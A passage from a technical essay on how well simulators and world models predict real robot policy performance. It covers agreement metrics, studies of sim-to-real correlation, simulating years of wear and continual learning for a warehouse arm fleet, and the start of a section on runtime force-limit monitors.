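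Some studies leave out part of this loop. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the world model received the first image and the actions that each policy had taken in real sessions, and only had to predict what those actions would do. A maker can't use this test on a policy that no robot has run yet.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose researchers test $N$ policies, and policy $i$ has a success rate of $R_i$ on the real robot and $S_i$ in the simulator. The most common measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation:

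$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Li and colleagues point out that a simulator can rank policies correctly without producing a straight line, and that $r$ becomes unstable when all the policies perform about equally well. Spearman's $\rho$ applies the same formula to ranks, but it treats a mix-up between two nearly equal policies like one between a good policy and a bad one. Li and colleagues therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation:

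$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order and zero otherwise. For each policy, the formula finds the largest difference in real performance between it and any policy the simulator misorders it with. It then averages these differences over all the policies, so the best possible score is zero.

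None of these measures checks whether the success rates themselves are right. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which covers a simulator for surgical robots, adds the mean bias error:

$$\mathrm{MBE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (S_i - R_i)$$

A positive value means that the simulator is too optimistic. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so some researchers also average their absolute sizes. *DreamTrue* (2026) shows the difference. Its world model had a bias of only 0.4 percentage points, but its average absolute error was 7.1 points. (The comparison was with a conventional simulator, not a real robot.)

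The following invented results show how a simulator can rank policies perfectly and still be badly wrong about their failures:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Real failures | Simulated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 98% | 5% | 2% |
| B | 90% | 96% | 10% | 4% |
| C | 80% | 92% | 20% | 8% |

Here $r$ is exactly 1 and the MMRV is 0, although the real arms fail two and a half times as often as the simulated ones and the mean bias is 7 points. A maker can use the simulator to choose the best policy, A, but one who uses the simulated failure rate to plan for dropped cartons will expect 288,000 drops a month across the fleet's 14.4 million picks and get 720,000.

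If the simulator swapped the scores of A and B, the MMRV would be $(0.05+0.05+0)/3 = 0.033$. This penalty is small because the two policies perform similarly in reality. Li and colleagues wanted to help researchers choose between policies, so they aimed for correct relative performance rather than an exact reproduction of real behaviour. A safety engineer, however, usually needs the absolute rate.

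### Results on real robots

The conference version of *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* reports a strong correlation between how policies perform in SIMPLER's simulations and how they perform on real robots. It draws on more than 1,500 paired evaluations, covering two kinds of robot and eight families of tasks. The policies included RT-1-X and Octo, which were current in 2024.

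Later results were less favourable. In *AutoEval*, SIMPLER's scores followed human-run tests less closely than scores from automated tests on real robots did. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared SIMPLER and two newer simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM, with 1,115 real runs. The policies tested were five newer vision-language-action models, which follow written instructions. SIMPLER's average rank correlation was 0.40, compared with 0.70 for REALM.

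These averages are uncertain, because each comparison ranks only five policies and each policy had five real runs per task and type of disturbance. A random ranking of five policies would have a 14 in 120 chance of reaching a rank correlation of 0.70 or better.

Jain and colleagues' reconstructed scenes did better in their own tests. The average $r$ was 0.9 in their preprint, with no scene below 0.81, and 0.83 in the conference version, which covers 600 real runs. They also tested the same policies in LIBERO, an older hand-built simulator, where nearly all scored between 90% and 95% even though some performed well on real robots and others badly.

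Researchers can also check a simulator against RoboArena, a network that compares policies on real robots in different places. Jain and colleagues' scores had a correlation of 0.98 with RoboArena's, but they caution that their scenes contain only rigid objects and cover a small part of what RoboArena tests. Such scenes could include a carton, which is nearly rigid, but not the film around it. In *SimFoundry* (2026), software builds the scenes automatically, and researchers can start a simulated run halfway through a task. Scoring the later steps separately raised the average correlation from 0.902 to 0.951.

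Results for world models vary more. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports nearly perfect agreement with RoboArena for eight policies, using 100 hours of computing on one type of graphics processor. Google DeepMind made a similar comparison with its video generator, Veo, using several versions of its own robot policies. In *PlayWorld* (2026), predictions from a world model trained on a robot's unsupervised play agreed fairly well with real tests of other policies. But Jain and colleagues found that Ctrl-World, an open world model, often generated false outcomes when the robot touched something, and its MMRV was 0.22.

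| Test | Kind of simulator | Policies | Real trials | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* | Hand-built | 5 | 5 per policy, task and disturbance | $\rho$ = 0.40 |
| PolaRiS preprint, by Jain and colleagues | Reconstructed | 4 | 20 per policy in each of 6 scenes | $r$ = 0.9 |
| *RoboWorld* | World model | 8 | RoboArena's results | $r$ = 0.989 |
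| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | World model, given real actions | 6 | 90 sessions per policy | $r$ = 0.983 |
| *PlayWorld* | World model | Several | 20 per policy | $r$ = 0.877 |

Simulators are less reliable at predicting absolute success rates. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two world models with real runs of three policies on three tasks, and both models made the tasks look easier than they were. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality. The paper argues that this bias does little harm, because a policy that is much better in the simulator is still likely to be better on the robot. That is reasonable for choosing between very different policies, but it doesn't help a maker decide whether the better policy is good enough to work beside people.

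### Whether robots fail in the same way

A simulator can match a robot's real success rate even when the simulated robot fails for the wrong reasons. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models for this problem in *WorldFailBench*. They ran policies in each model and in a reference environment, and experts labelled how and when each failed attempt went wrong. The main test covered five policies and 20 two-armed robot tasks, with 50 runs of each combination. Its reference was a conventional simulator, so the results mostly show how well two kinds of simulator agree. A smaller test used 400 runs on a real humanoid.

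When Zhang and colleagues ran the reference simulator twice, success rates from the two runs correlated at 0.942. The best world model reached 0.597, and two models had negative correlations. The best model's correlation is far below the 0.989 in *RoboWorld*, partly because the studies calculate the correlation differently. Zhang and colleagues calculated it within each task and then averaged the results, whereas RoboArena's scores combine many tasks, so errors on single tasks can cancel out.

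Agreement with the reference runs on the stage of failure was close to zero for all seven models, including the one that predicted success best. In a task that required the robot to arrange blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of reference runs and while placing it in 16%. In DreamDojo, a world model, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would therefore try to improve placing when the policy needed a better grasp.

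Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes that made a policy fail. Turning a bottle from −60° to −80° cut one policy's success from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such pairs of conditions, the models understated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons.

The test is somewhat harsh, because the researchers chose pairs where the reference results changed sharply. A model that predicted the same sharp fall, but at −90°, would count as missing it. Even so, a maker who relied on that model would wrongly expect the arm to cope with a bottle at −80°.

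Conventional simulators can also be wrong about which changes reduce success most. On the real robots in *A Practical Recipe*, unfamiliar objects reduced success most, followed by new layouts, while changes in lighting and blur had the least effect. In VLA-Arena, new layouts reduced success most, and SIMPLER had no test with unfamiliar objects. Only REALM ranked the changes in the same order as the real robots. New packaging in the warehouse is an unfamiliar object, so a simulator without such a test would leave out one of the main reasons for testing again.

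### Correcting scores with a few real trials

A maker can correct a biased score without rebuilding the simulator, using a method from survey statistics. It runs the policy in $N$ simulated scenes, repeats $n$ randomly chosen ones on a real arm, and adds the average difference:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(R_j - S_j)$$

Here $S$ and $R$ are 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. Suppose the policy succeeds in 96% of 10,000 simulated scenes, and the maker repeats 100 of them with a real arm. In those 100, the simulated arm succeeds 97 times and the real one 90 times. The difference is 7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is $96 - 7 = 89\%$.

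The correction removes the bias on average, but it may not save any real trials. If the simulated and real outcomes differ in 9 of the 100 scenes, the standard error of the corrected estimate is 2.9 points, compared with 3.0 from the 100 real trials alone. If they differ in only 3 scenes, the standard error falls to 1.7 points, which would otherwise take about 300 real trials. To save real trials, the simulator therefore has to predict which individual picks will fail, and a high correlation between average success rates doesn't show that it can.

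The estimate also applies only to the policy, arms and cartons in the paired trials. A maker who reuses the 7-point correction for the next version assumes that the simulator's bias has not changed.

### Correcting the simulator itself

*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) uses real runs to correct the simulator. After a robot attempts a task, the software replays the same control program in simulation, and a coding agent compares the two recordings. If the simulated robot behaved differently, the agent edits the simulator and reruns the program until it judges that the important behaviour matches. The agent then writes four possible repairs to the robot's software, tests them in the corrected simulator and chooses what to run on the real robot next.

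This process took five real runs per task, or about ten minutes with the robot. In 30 later trials of moving plates, folding towels and scanning barcodes, the robots succeeded 26 times, while the best competing method succeeded 3 times. Hu and colleagues also ran a larger comparison in which a second simulator replaced the real robot. In that comparison, removing the replay and the simulated tests of repairs lowered success at scanning barcodes from 85% to 58%. That version also skipped the step in which the agent writes down possible causes, so the corrected simulator may not account for the whole difference.

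These results show that the repairs worked, but not that the simulator was accurate. The agent judges whether a replay matches without any numerical measure of agreement. Different errors can also produce the same replay. If a simulated arm holds a carton that the real one dropped, the agent could lower the friction of the cardboard or weaken the gripper. Either change might reproduce that drop, but they would give different results for a heavier carton.

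The maker of the packing arms could also use replay to find out when the simulator needs correcting. The maker could save a set of movements that the simulator reproduced well in the first month and repeat them on the same arm later. If the match became worse, the arm or its surroundings would have changed.

*Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) describes Surrealist, which applies a similar idea to mobile robots by turning records of real operation into tests. Surrealist takes a robot's path and sensor readings from a log and searches for a simulated scene in which the robot behaves as it did in the field. It then makes the scene harder step by step, looking for collisions and other unsafe behaviour. Starting from a real log keeps the new tests closer to conditions the robot may meet.

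MazraehKhatiri developed the method on drones and then adapted it to ANYbotics' inspection robots. In a six-month evaluation, it revealed weaknesses in the navigation software that manual tests had missed, and ANYbotics adopted it as a check before each release. Avoiding obstacles depends mostly on their shape and position, which are easier to recreate in simulation than the friction between a gripper and plastic film. The success at ANYbotics is therefore more encouraging for mobile robots than for packing arms.

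### After the policy or the robot changes

A correlation describes one set of policies, on one kind of robot, during one period. The packing arms' policies would differ from that set because successive monthly versions would probably perform almost equally well.

Suppose a simulator's score for each policy is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the real success rates of the policies vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation is

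$$r = \frac{25}{\sqrt{25^2+3^2}} = 0.99$$

Suppose the maker uses the same simulator to compare two monthly versions with real success rates of 94% and 95%. The better version will score higher in the simulator only about 59% of the time. Running more simulated picks won't help, because the 3-point error comes from the simulator and not from chance.

About 8,000 real picks with each version would usually be enough to detect the difference. One arm would need 14 hours per version, and the whole fleet 16 minutes. For ordinary drops, a short real trial may therefore be more useful than a very good simulator. The case for simulation is stronger for tests that would be dangerous on a real arm, but 20 or even 90 real runs per policy are far too few to show that simulation predicts rare accidents.

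Repeatedly using a simulator to choose policies can also make its scores less reliable. If the maker trains ten equally good policies each month and releases the one with the highest simulated score, that score will tend to be too high, by about 4.6 points on average with the same 3-point error. The published correlations come mostly from policies that weren't chosen with the simulator being tested, so they don't include this effect.

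The simulator may also change. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) examined five world models on 17 tasks from WorldGym, a test of whether a world model preserves real differences between policies. A video model usually refines each image in several steps, and using fewer steps saves time. With only two steps, some of the models ranked the policy Octo above the policy OpenVLA, the reverse of their order on the real robot. A maker that sped up its simulator this way would need to validate it again, even if the robots and policies had not changed.

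No published study seems to have validated a simulator against real robots and then repeated the comparison after the policies or the robots had changed. The later tests of SIMPLER come closest. SIMPLER's weaker results with newer policies suggest that agreement may not last, but *A Practical Recipe* also used a different robot and different tasks, so the policies may not be the cause. *Physical Canvas* (2026) compared a world model with three batches of real scenes collected at different times. This checks whether agreement holds from one batch to the next, but all the batches used the same three policies, and none tested the effect of wear.

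A basic recheck would take little robot time. After an update, the maker could repeat 100 simulated scenes on its most worn and least worn arms, which would take each arm ten minutes at normal speed. Placing the cartons to match the simulated scenes would take longer. With so few trials, the maker would notice a bias that had grown by 10 or 15 points, but not one that had grown by 2.

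## Simulating years of wear, new surroundings and further learning

The maker can repeat 100 scenes after an update to measure how well the simulator works at that point. But before the first sale, the maker has to judge how future policies will perform on worn gearboxes, when neither exists yet. A lifetime simulation would have to produce both by simulating a fleet as it works, wears and learns for five years.

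### One simulated month

For the warehouse, a month in such a simulation would run roughly like this:

1. Each arm packs cartons with the current policy, and the simulator stores what the cameras and joint sensors register.
2. A wear model adds the month's use to every gearbox, brake and gripper pad, and adjusts friction, play and braking to match. A sensor model shifts the camera positions and joint readings slightly.
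3. A model of the surroundings changes the cartons, the lighting and the layout, partly at random and partly because of how the arms stacked things.
4. The maker's training program builds a new policy from the stored data.
5. The maker's release rules determine which arms get the new policy, and simulated technicians recalibrate arms and replace parts on the usual schedule.

The next month starts from the resulting state. Step 4 has to use the real training program, because some faults come from the program itself. For instance, if it throws away failed picks, each new policy learns from fewer of the difficult cartons. The release schedule matters too, because a bad version that stays in service for a month also collects the data for the next version.

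The maker would have to run the whole simulation many times, because small differences in experience compound. If arm 17 happens to get thirty crushed cartons in March, data about them enters April's training set, and April's policy affects what the fleet records in May. Researchers often repeat an experiment with only three random seeds, the starting values for a program's random choices. *LiMoDE* (2026), a paper on a lifelong-learning method for robot arms, averages its simulated results over three seeds. If one simulated fleet in twenty went badly wrong, three runs would miss the problem 86% of the time. The maker would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the same reasoning that gives $3/\lambda$ hours for real arms.

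### Computing time

Nguyen and colleagues cite speeds for two kinds of simulator. GaussGym, which combines realistic images with physics, computes over 100,000 steps a second across many parallel copies. DreamDojo, a learned world model, generates 10.81 images a second.

If each GaussGym step covers a fiftieth of a second of robot time, it simulates 2,000 robot-hours per hour, and one life of the fleet takes

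$$\frac{1{,}460{,}000\ \text{h}}{2{,}000} = 730\ \text{h} \approx 30\ \text{days}$$

Simulating the same life takes 20 months if the contact between gripper and film has to be computed in steps of a thousandth of a second. If each image covered a tenth of a second, DreamDojo would run only slightly faster than real time, so it would need 3.1 years even with a separate copy for each arm.

The 30-day figure is also optimistic because each arm's months have to be simulated in order. If 4,096 copies share GaussGym's total speed, each runs at about half the speed of a real arm. At that speed, simulating the fleet's working life would take nearly seven years. The fleet needs only 50 copies, so the maker could use the rest to simulate about 80 more of its working lives in the same time. With fewer copies, each would run faster, by an amount that depends on the hardware.

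A practical simulation would therefore have to skip most of the work. A real arm makes 288,000 picks a month. The simulator could run 2,000 of them, multiply the resulting wear by 144 and jump to the next month. One fleet life would then contain 10,000 simulated hours, which would take five hours to run at the higher GaussGym speed, and 100 lives would take three weeks. But rare events would nearly disappear. An event that happens once in 100,000 picks would occur 144 times a month in the real fleet but about once in the simulated one, so the learning program would train on different experience.

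Retraining adds to this. If building one policy takes ten hours, the sixty updates take 600 hours, or 25 days, and they also have to run in order. A hundred lives would need 60,000 hours of training, compared with 500 hours of simulated packing. If each arm learned separately, they would need fifty times as much training. The maker could save time with a smaller network or shorter training, but it would then be testing a different learning process from the one it plans to use.

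### Wear in gears, motors and sensors

Engineers already have equations for wear. *FLUID* (2026), a paper mainly about a neural network, includes a model of mechanical degradation in which wear $D_W$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{dD_W}{dt} = \frac{A_v P}{H}\,\frac{ds}{dt} + A_a R$$

Here $P$ is the load, $H$ the hardness of the surface, $ds/dt$ the sliding speed, $R$ the roughness, and $A_v$ and $A_a$ are constants. The first term is Archard's law, a standard rule for sliding wear. If a new policy increases both load and sliding speed by 10%, that term grows by 21%. In the model, debris and thinning lubricant also reduce the load the part can carry. The amount of debris fluctuates at random, so two identical gearboxes used in the same way can age differently.

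Many robot joints use harmonic drives, compact gears with a flexible toothed ring. *Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis of Transmission Error in Harmonic Drive Systems* (2023) describes models of their stiffness, friction and positioning errors, including a joint that engineers reproduced in Gazebo and MATLAB. A simulator can therefore include a detailed model of the gear, but somebody still has to supply the right values as the gear ages. Friction alone is not a reliable measure of wear because it also depends on load and temperature, so a cold gearbox could look like a worn one. *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots* (2026) draws on research that tries to identify wear despite these effects.

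The maker could collect the values through regular inspections. In *Prognostic Framework for Robotic Manipulators Operating Under Dynamic Task Severities* (2024), the robot periodically performs the same calibrated movements, and engineers measure how accurately it positions the end of its arm. Data from ordinary work would be hard to compare because the tasks vary. Inspecting fifty arms every month would give the maker 3,000 measurements over five years, but it would have none of them before the first sale.

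Sensor drift also needs a model. A simple one adds a small random shift each month, so the typical error after 60 months is $\sqrt{60}$, or about 7.7, times the monthly shift. If a camera mount turns by 0.1°, a carton one metre away appears about 1.7 mm from its true position. Recalibration removes the error, so the simulated error depends on the maintenance schedule as much as on the sensor.

A robot may also cope with gradual wear for a long time and then change its behavior abruptly. In *Adaptive Control Strategy for Quadruped Robots in Actuator Degradation Scenarios* (2023), a simulated four-legged robot performed almost normally while each of its actuators had lost less than 25% of its capability. Beyond a certain point, the robot stopped walking and only tried to stay upright. A simulation that ended at a 20% loss would not have revealed this change.

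### Wear and learning in the same simulation

In a real fleet, the policy determines how fast the joints wear, and worn joints change what the policy learns next. Most published simulations model only one of these effects.

Li, Zeng and Li (2026), in *RUL-Aware RRT*, simulated how use wears out the joints of a six-jointed arm. They gave a new joint 1,000 units of remaining life and calculated what was left after a total rotation $\theta$:

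$$\mathrm{RUL} = 1000\left(1-\frac{\theta}{1000}\right)^{p}$$

Their motion planner then favoured the joints with the most life left. After 80 pick-and-place tasks with $p = 0.8$, the weakest joint had 733 units of life left, compared with 704 under an ordinary planner. With $p = 1.5$, the advantage shrank to about 0.5%. The planner follows fixed rules and doesn't learn. The formula leaves the joint's strength and friction unchanged, so a joint moves like new until its life runs out. The paper presents $p = 1.5$ as wear that speeds up near failure, but under the formula wear slows down, with the joint losing 65% of its life in the first half of its use.

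The other half appears in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026). The researchers trained policies on simulated robots with weakened joints. If a joint has health $h$ between 0 and 1 and the policy commands an action $a$, the robot carries out only $h \times a$. A second network estimates each joint's health from the last ten observations and actions, and the policy uses the estimate to shift work to stronger joints. This raised success at stacking cubes from 12.2% to 27.4%. Training on weakened joints without the estimate gave 11.1%, so the estimate helped. But the researchers picked the health values at random and normally kept them fixed during each attempt, so the policy's actions could not wear out a joint.

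In *Prolonging Tool Life* (2025), the way the policy uses a tool does affect its training. The simulator calculates the stress in the tool and its remaining life, and the policy gets a higher reward for making the tool last. Real tools later broke close to where the simulation had predicted the shortest life. The paper notes that the best way to use a tool may change as the tool weakens, which its single fixed policy can't take into account.

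That study comes closest to the complete loop, although it models damage to a tool rather than wear in the robot's own joints. The warehouse has fifty arms with seven joints each, as well as cameras, changing cartons and monthly releases. Nobody seems to have published a simulation that combines all of these.

A simulation that combines wear, new surroundings and further learning should report the condition of the robot's body separately from its success rate. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) warns that learning from operation can hide hardware drift, such as worn gripper pads or a camera mount that has moved. If the packing policy learned to squeeze harder as the pads wore down, success could stay at 95% until they failed, and technicians would have no reason to check them before then.

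### Benchmarks for lifelong learning

Researchers have paid much more attention to new tasks than to wear. Nguyen and colleagues list the main benchmarks, simulators and datasets for humanoids, and LIBERO is the only one aimed at lifelong learning. They found no benchmark in which a humanoid must improve from its own experience in service while both its surroundings and its body change, and they consider this the most important gap they identified.

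In LIBERO, released in 2023, a simulated arm learns ten tabletop tasks one after another in each of four main suites, which vary the goals, the objects, the positions or the length of the task. Researchers retest the earlier tasks after each new one. Nguyen and colleagues highlight two findings. A policy simply trained further on each new task learned later tasks better than policies trained with methods designed for lifelong learning, but it also forgot more. Ordinary supervised training beforehand could also make later learning worse. Both findings would matter to a maker that assumed a larger initial dataset or a specialised learning method must be an improvement.

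Researchers still use LIBERO, sometimes with a different schedule. *RIFAR* (2026), for example, trains a policy on six tasks together and then adds four more one at a time. The simulated arm shows no wear by the last task, so LIBERO covers the forgetting that sixty updates might cause but not the wear on the robot.

DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme, which began in 2017, developed measures of how well a system keeps its performance on earlier tasks, how much learning one task helps with later or earlier ones, and how its final performance and learning speed compare with those of a system trained on a single task. To calculate them, researchers need to know when one task ends and the next begins. The packing arms have no such boundaries, because they do only one task for five years while the cartons and gearboxes change.

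More recent benchmarks add other kinds of change:

- *RoboCasa365* (2026) has a robot learn 65 basic tasks, then three sets of 20 longer ones, the last with at least six stages each.
- *EvoNav-Bench* (2026) gives a robot a series of navigation tasks in a building whose contents change between them. The three recent navigation systems that it tested coped poorly.
- *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) changes the scene while the robot is in the middle of a task.

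*Physical AI* (2026), a survey with the same main title as the paper on hardware drift, reports that most benchmarks last seconds or minutes, and that reliability over one timescale doesn't guarantee reliability over another. Researchers sometimes build longer histories by joining short ones. *Learning to Forget* (2026), a study of robot memory, combined 5 or 25 simulated episodes and gave them invented dates. This can test whether a robot recalls what happened on a given date, but nothing the robot did in one episode could affect the next. *Learning to Live* (2026) followed a real robot through one continuous day, and notes that simulators still struggle with sustained changes in the surroundings and with the long-term consequences of a robot's actions.

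Nguyen and colleagues regard the missing benchmark as mainly an engineering task, because GaussGym can reconstruct real places and another platform, Genie Sim 3.0, can generate and score over 100,000 test scenarios. This seems too optimistic about simulating wear, since neither platform includes measurements of how a joint's use affects its later behaviour. Collecting them takes years of inspections or accelerated tests on real gearboxes.

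### Returning deployment logs to the simulator

A simulation can stay closer to reality if engineers keep correcting it with records from working robots. *Arcadia* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes its framework as full-lifecycle, meaning that it loops from data collection through simulation and training to deployment and back. A humanoid explores a building, software turns its recordings into editable scenes in Isaac Sim, and a model trains in those scenes before running on the robot.

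The robot's logs then return to the simulator in three forms. Task feedback scores each step of an attempt by reward, progress towards the goal, and how well the robot's predictions matched its observations. Scene feedback adds unfamiliar objects and poor lighting to the simulated building, so the glossy film could appear in the simulation soon after it reached the warehouse. Robot feedback records joint states, motor loads and breaches of physical limits, such as a step that was too high.

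The feedback helped a little, raising success on three navigation benchmarks by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points over the same system without it. When the researchers replaced the detailed task feedback with a simple record of success or failure, success on one of these benchmarks fell from 50.1% to 48.8%, which erased most of the gain there.

On a real humanoid, *Arcadia* completed 46 of 100 navigation tasks and 27 of 100 manipulation tasks, while the baselines completed 13 and 9, respectively. That is a much larger difference, but the real trials didn't test *Arcadia* without feedback, so it may come mostly from the better training data. Gao and colleagues don't report how many times they completed the loop. They use the robot's telemetry to keep movements within the machine's limits but don't model how those limits change with age.

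*Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses real experience to learn the simulator's physics. It trains the policy under many variations of the learned physics, and the deployed policy then identifies which variation applies. A real quadrotor recovered from a recurring change of wind in about one second, five times faster than with a method that refitted its model each time. Gearbox wear is a different problem because it keeps getting worse instead of returning to a condition the policy has already seen.

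### A hundred attempts per task

The effects of continued learning can appear quickly, even without wear. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, gave simulated robots 100 attempts at each of ten tasks, such as sorting blocks or recycling cups. A large AI model, the orchestrator, writes a short program for each attempt, decides when to use the learned policy and when to use scripted movements, and keeps notes on what worked. The researchers compared three systems:

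- One kept its policy frozen and changed only its notes.
- One also retrained the policy every 30 attempts and always installed the result.
- Robo-COP, the new system, retrained only when it had useful data and a reason to, and installed a new policy only after a trial in service.

Each system then attempted 50 new arrangements of every task. Robo-COP succeeded in 73.8% of them on average, compared with 65.8% for scheduled retraining and 64.8% for the frozen policy. Robo-COP had rejected 5 of its 12 retrained policies.

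The results behind these averages varied widely by task. On the task of sorting blocks by their initial position, all three systems got worse late in the run. The frozen-policy system had succeeded in 61% of its 100 attempts, then succeeded on only 6% of the new arrangements. Its policy had not changed, so its accumulated notes are the likely cause. Without this task, Robo-COP's average lead over the frozen-policy system would drop from 9 points to 4. On three of the six tasks where Robo-COP adopted a new policy, it finished below the frozen-policy system, by as much as 18 points.

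Four tasks also show how far two histories can diverge. Robo-COP kept its original policy on these tasks, so it differed from the frozen-policy system only in its notes and experience, and the first 30 attempts were identical. Yet its final success rate ranged from 10 percentage points below the other system's to 30 points above it. A 30-point gap is too large to be explained by chance in the final 50 tests. However, the researchers ran each system only once per task, so it is unknown how much the results would vary if they repeated the whole process.

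A lifetime simulation therefore has to include any memory the robot uses, even if its policy stays frozen. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) introduces a benchmark for software agents with frozen models whose reliability changes as they summarise old records and accumulate similar memories. The benchmark also tests for regressions after someone replaces the underlying model, a change similar to the warehouse's monthly updates.

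A hundred attempts is still a short life. A packing arm makes that many picks in ten minutes.

### Four measures of a changing robot

Nguyen and colleagues propose four measures for a robot's performance over time. Let $\bar u_\tau$ be its average performance between two updates, for example the share of successful picks, and let a fault or other change occur at step $\tau_0$. The adaptation rate $\eta$ is the inverse of the number of steps $\Delta$ that the robot needs to get back to nearly its old performance $\bar u_{\tau_0^-}$, with a tolerance $\epsilon$:

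$$\eta(\tau_0) = \frac{1}{\Delta}, \qquad \Delta = \min\{\delta : \bar u_{\tau_0+\delta} \ge (1-\epsilon)\,\bar u_{\tau_0^-}\}$$

The transient cost $A$ is the performance lost on the way. If $d_\delta$ is the gap between the old performance and the performance $\delta$ steps after the change, then

$$A = d_0 + d_1 + \dots + d_\Delta$$

Suppose an arm succeeds in 95% of its picks until a gripper finger bends. Over the next four months its success rates are 0.70, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.94. With a tolerance of 2%, it has recovered once it reaches $0.98 \times 0.95 = 0.931$. The month of the fault counts as step zero, so this takes three steps and the adaptation rate is 1/3. The transient cost is

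$$0.25 + 0.15 + 0.07 + 0.01 = 0.48$$

At 288,000 picks a month, this means about 138,000 additional failures. The measure depends on the length of a step, so the same decline measured weekly would give a number about four times as large. Makers with different update schedules would have to convert this number into failed picks before comparing their robots.

Both measures need a moment when something changed, but wear is gradual. If an arm's success rate falls by 0.1 percentage points a month, every month is within 2% of the one before, but after five years the rate has gone from 95% to 89%. The maker could catch this by comparing each month's success rate with that of the version it originally approved.

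The forgetting rate compares each of the robot's skills with the best level that skill ever reached. If $a_k(\tau)$ is its performance on skill $k$ and $\mathcal K$ is the set of skills, then

$$\varphi(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal K|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal K}\left[\max_{\tau'\le\tau} a_k(\tau') - a_k(\tau)\right]$$

Chance can inflate this number. If a skill stays at 95% and the maker tests it with 100 picks after every update, the best of sixty results will be about 99%, so the formula shows about 4 points of forgetting even though the arm has forgotten nothing. Averaging over skills can hide a large loss. If one of twenty skills falls from 99% to 59%, the average falls by only 2 points, even if that skill is keeping clear of people.

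The safety-regression rate is the share of steps at which the robot's state $s_\tau$ is outside its permitted region $C$:

$$\sigma(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau\le T}\mathbf{1}[s_\tau \notin C(s_\tau)]$$

If 3 of 60 versions break a protected limit, $\sigma$ is 0.05, no matter how serious the breaches were. The formula also checks each version against a region defined by that same version. To detect the loss of a safety skill, the maker would have to use the previous version's region, $C(s_{\tau-1})$, which is probably what Nguyen and colleagues intend.

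They add that a slow recovery can mean either a poor learning method or an unusually difficult fault. No two faults on real arms are quite alike, but in a simulator the maker can test several learning methods on the same bent finger, in the same month, and compare them.

### Errors that accumulate

One objection is that a lifetime simulation compounds its own errors. If the simulated gearboxes wear slightly too fast, the policy trains on the wrong movements, which changes the wear again. An error that grows by 2% a month is 3.3 times as large after sixty months. A simulator that models today's arms very well could still be useless for year five, and no one could find out until then.

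Supporters can reply that the simulation only has to find ways things could go wrong, which engineers can then check separately. It doesn't have to predict the fleet's actual future. Suppose that in 4 of 100 simulated lives, the policy learns to drag cartons because worn joints make lifting slow, and the dragging wears out the gripper pads. The maker can fit a worn gearbox to a real arm, train the policy on data from that arm and see whether it begins to drag cartons. The check takes days, and its result doesn't depend on whether the simulation correctly predicted when the gearbox would wear out.

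This reply works well for the risk assessment before sale, which begins with a list of hazards and needs no exact forecast. But it works only when the simulation reveals a problem. If a hundred simulated lives show none, the fleet may be safe, or the simulator may leave out whatever would have caused one. The second explanation is a serious possibility, since the world models in *WorldFailBench* usually understated sudden losses of performance. The maker also can't treat 4 bad lives in 100 as a 4% risk, because that share depends on the simulation's uncertain wear rates and carton changes.

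Once the arms are in service, the maker can limit the errors by restarting the simulation every month from the measured state of the fleet and simulating only a year ahead. The same 2% monthly error then grows to 27%. But the maker cannot use this method for the assessment before the first sale, because no arms are in service to measure.

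## Monitoring a robot while it works

Unlike a simulation that the maker restarts every month, a runtime monitor can detect that a carton is slipping now, and it is useful if it raises the alarm early enough for the arm to respond. Most monitors calculate a score several times a second and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Different monitors measure force and speed, the familiarity of the camera images, the policy's uncertainty, or progress on the task. Slow changes over weeks need a separate kind of monitor.

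### Limits on force and speed

The simplest monitors compare a physical measurement with a fixed limit. To detect a collision, an arm's controller can calculate the torque a joint should need for the current movement and subtract it from the measured torque. The difference is the score. If the limit is 20 newton-metres and the gripper is 0.8 m from the joint, a push of 25 N on the gripper stops the arm. The controller can repeat this calculation a thousand times a second. The calculation doesn't depend on how the policy works, so the same monitor can serve all sixty versions.

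Wear changes how hard a push must be to stop the arm. If extra friction in an old gearbox accounts for 8 newton-metres, a push of only 15 N against the arm's movement will stop it, and the arm may start stopping unnecessarily. A technician could raise the limit to 28 newton-metres, which restores the 25 N threshold. But if someone later replaces the gearbox and forgets to lower the limit, the arm won't stop until the push reaches 35 N.

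Like the verified boundary on motion, these limits miss some harms, such as a crushed carton.

### Unfamiliar inputs

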